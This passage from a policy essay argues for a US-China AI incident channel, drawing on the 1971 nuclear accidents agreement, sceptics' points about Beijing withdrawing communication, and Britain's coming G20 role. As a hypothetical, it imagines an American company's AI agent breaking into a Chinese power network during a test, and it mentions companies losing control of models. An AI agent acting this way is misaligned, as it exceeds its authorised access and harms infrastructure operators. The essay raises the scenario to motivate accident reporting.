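Sceptics of engagement can make a better argument from how Beijing has treated earlier channels. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and China declined. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Both episodes suggest that Beijing treats communication as a favour it can withdraw when relations worsen, which is when an emergency line would matter most. At the September summit the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS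 News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so they evidently know the existing arrangements are weak.

Sceptics can add that neither China nor the US can check what the other tells it. If a company in either country lost control of a model, its government might say nothing or blame someone else.

An incident channel does not need much trust to be useful. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network during a test that goes wrong. Chinese officials see an intrusion from the US and have to decide quickly whether it is an attack. If US officials can tell them what happened and how to shut the agent out, they can check that account against their own evidence before deciding whether to retaliate. Both governments benefit even if each assumes the worst of the other, because neither wants a conflict over an accident.

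The US and the Soviet Union reasoned this way in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They remained enemies for nearly 20 more years. CBS News reported that analysts judged the 2026 summit similarly. They saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

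The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the AI channel look more dependable than it is in one respect. A government usually knows where its warheads are, but an AI company may be the only one to know that its agent is not behaving as intended, and it may take weeks to notice or admit it. The usefulness of a hotline between governments therefore depends on each country's rules for when companies must report accidents. Yu observes that Chinese officials have little experience of AI and rely on the companies. She was not discussing incidents, but her observation suggests that reporting could be a weakness in Beijing. Western governments could reasonably use the dialogue to ask how quickly Chinese companies must report an accident, and should expect the same question in return.

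Yu's colleagues at Chatham House have given more thought to emergencies. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) examines how a crisis could lead to the global coordination that ordinary diplomacy has failed to produce, and recommends ways to prepare for one. A channel that officials have already practised using would be an obvious part of such preparation, since setting one up during a crisis would be much harder.

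Britain will have another chance to bring the US and China together when it takes over the presidency of the G20. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the role to lead on global guardrails against loss of control over AI, but needs the support of both countries. China is already a G20 member, so Britain would at least avoid repeating its 2023 argument over whether to invite it. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the US may now be harder to persuade than China.
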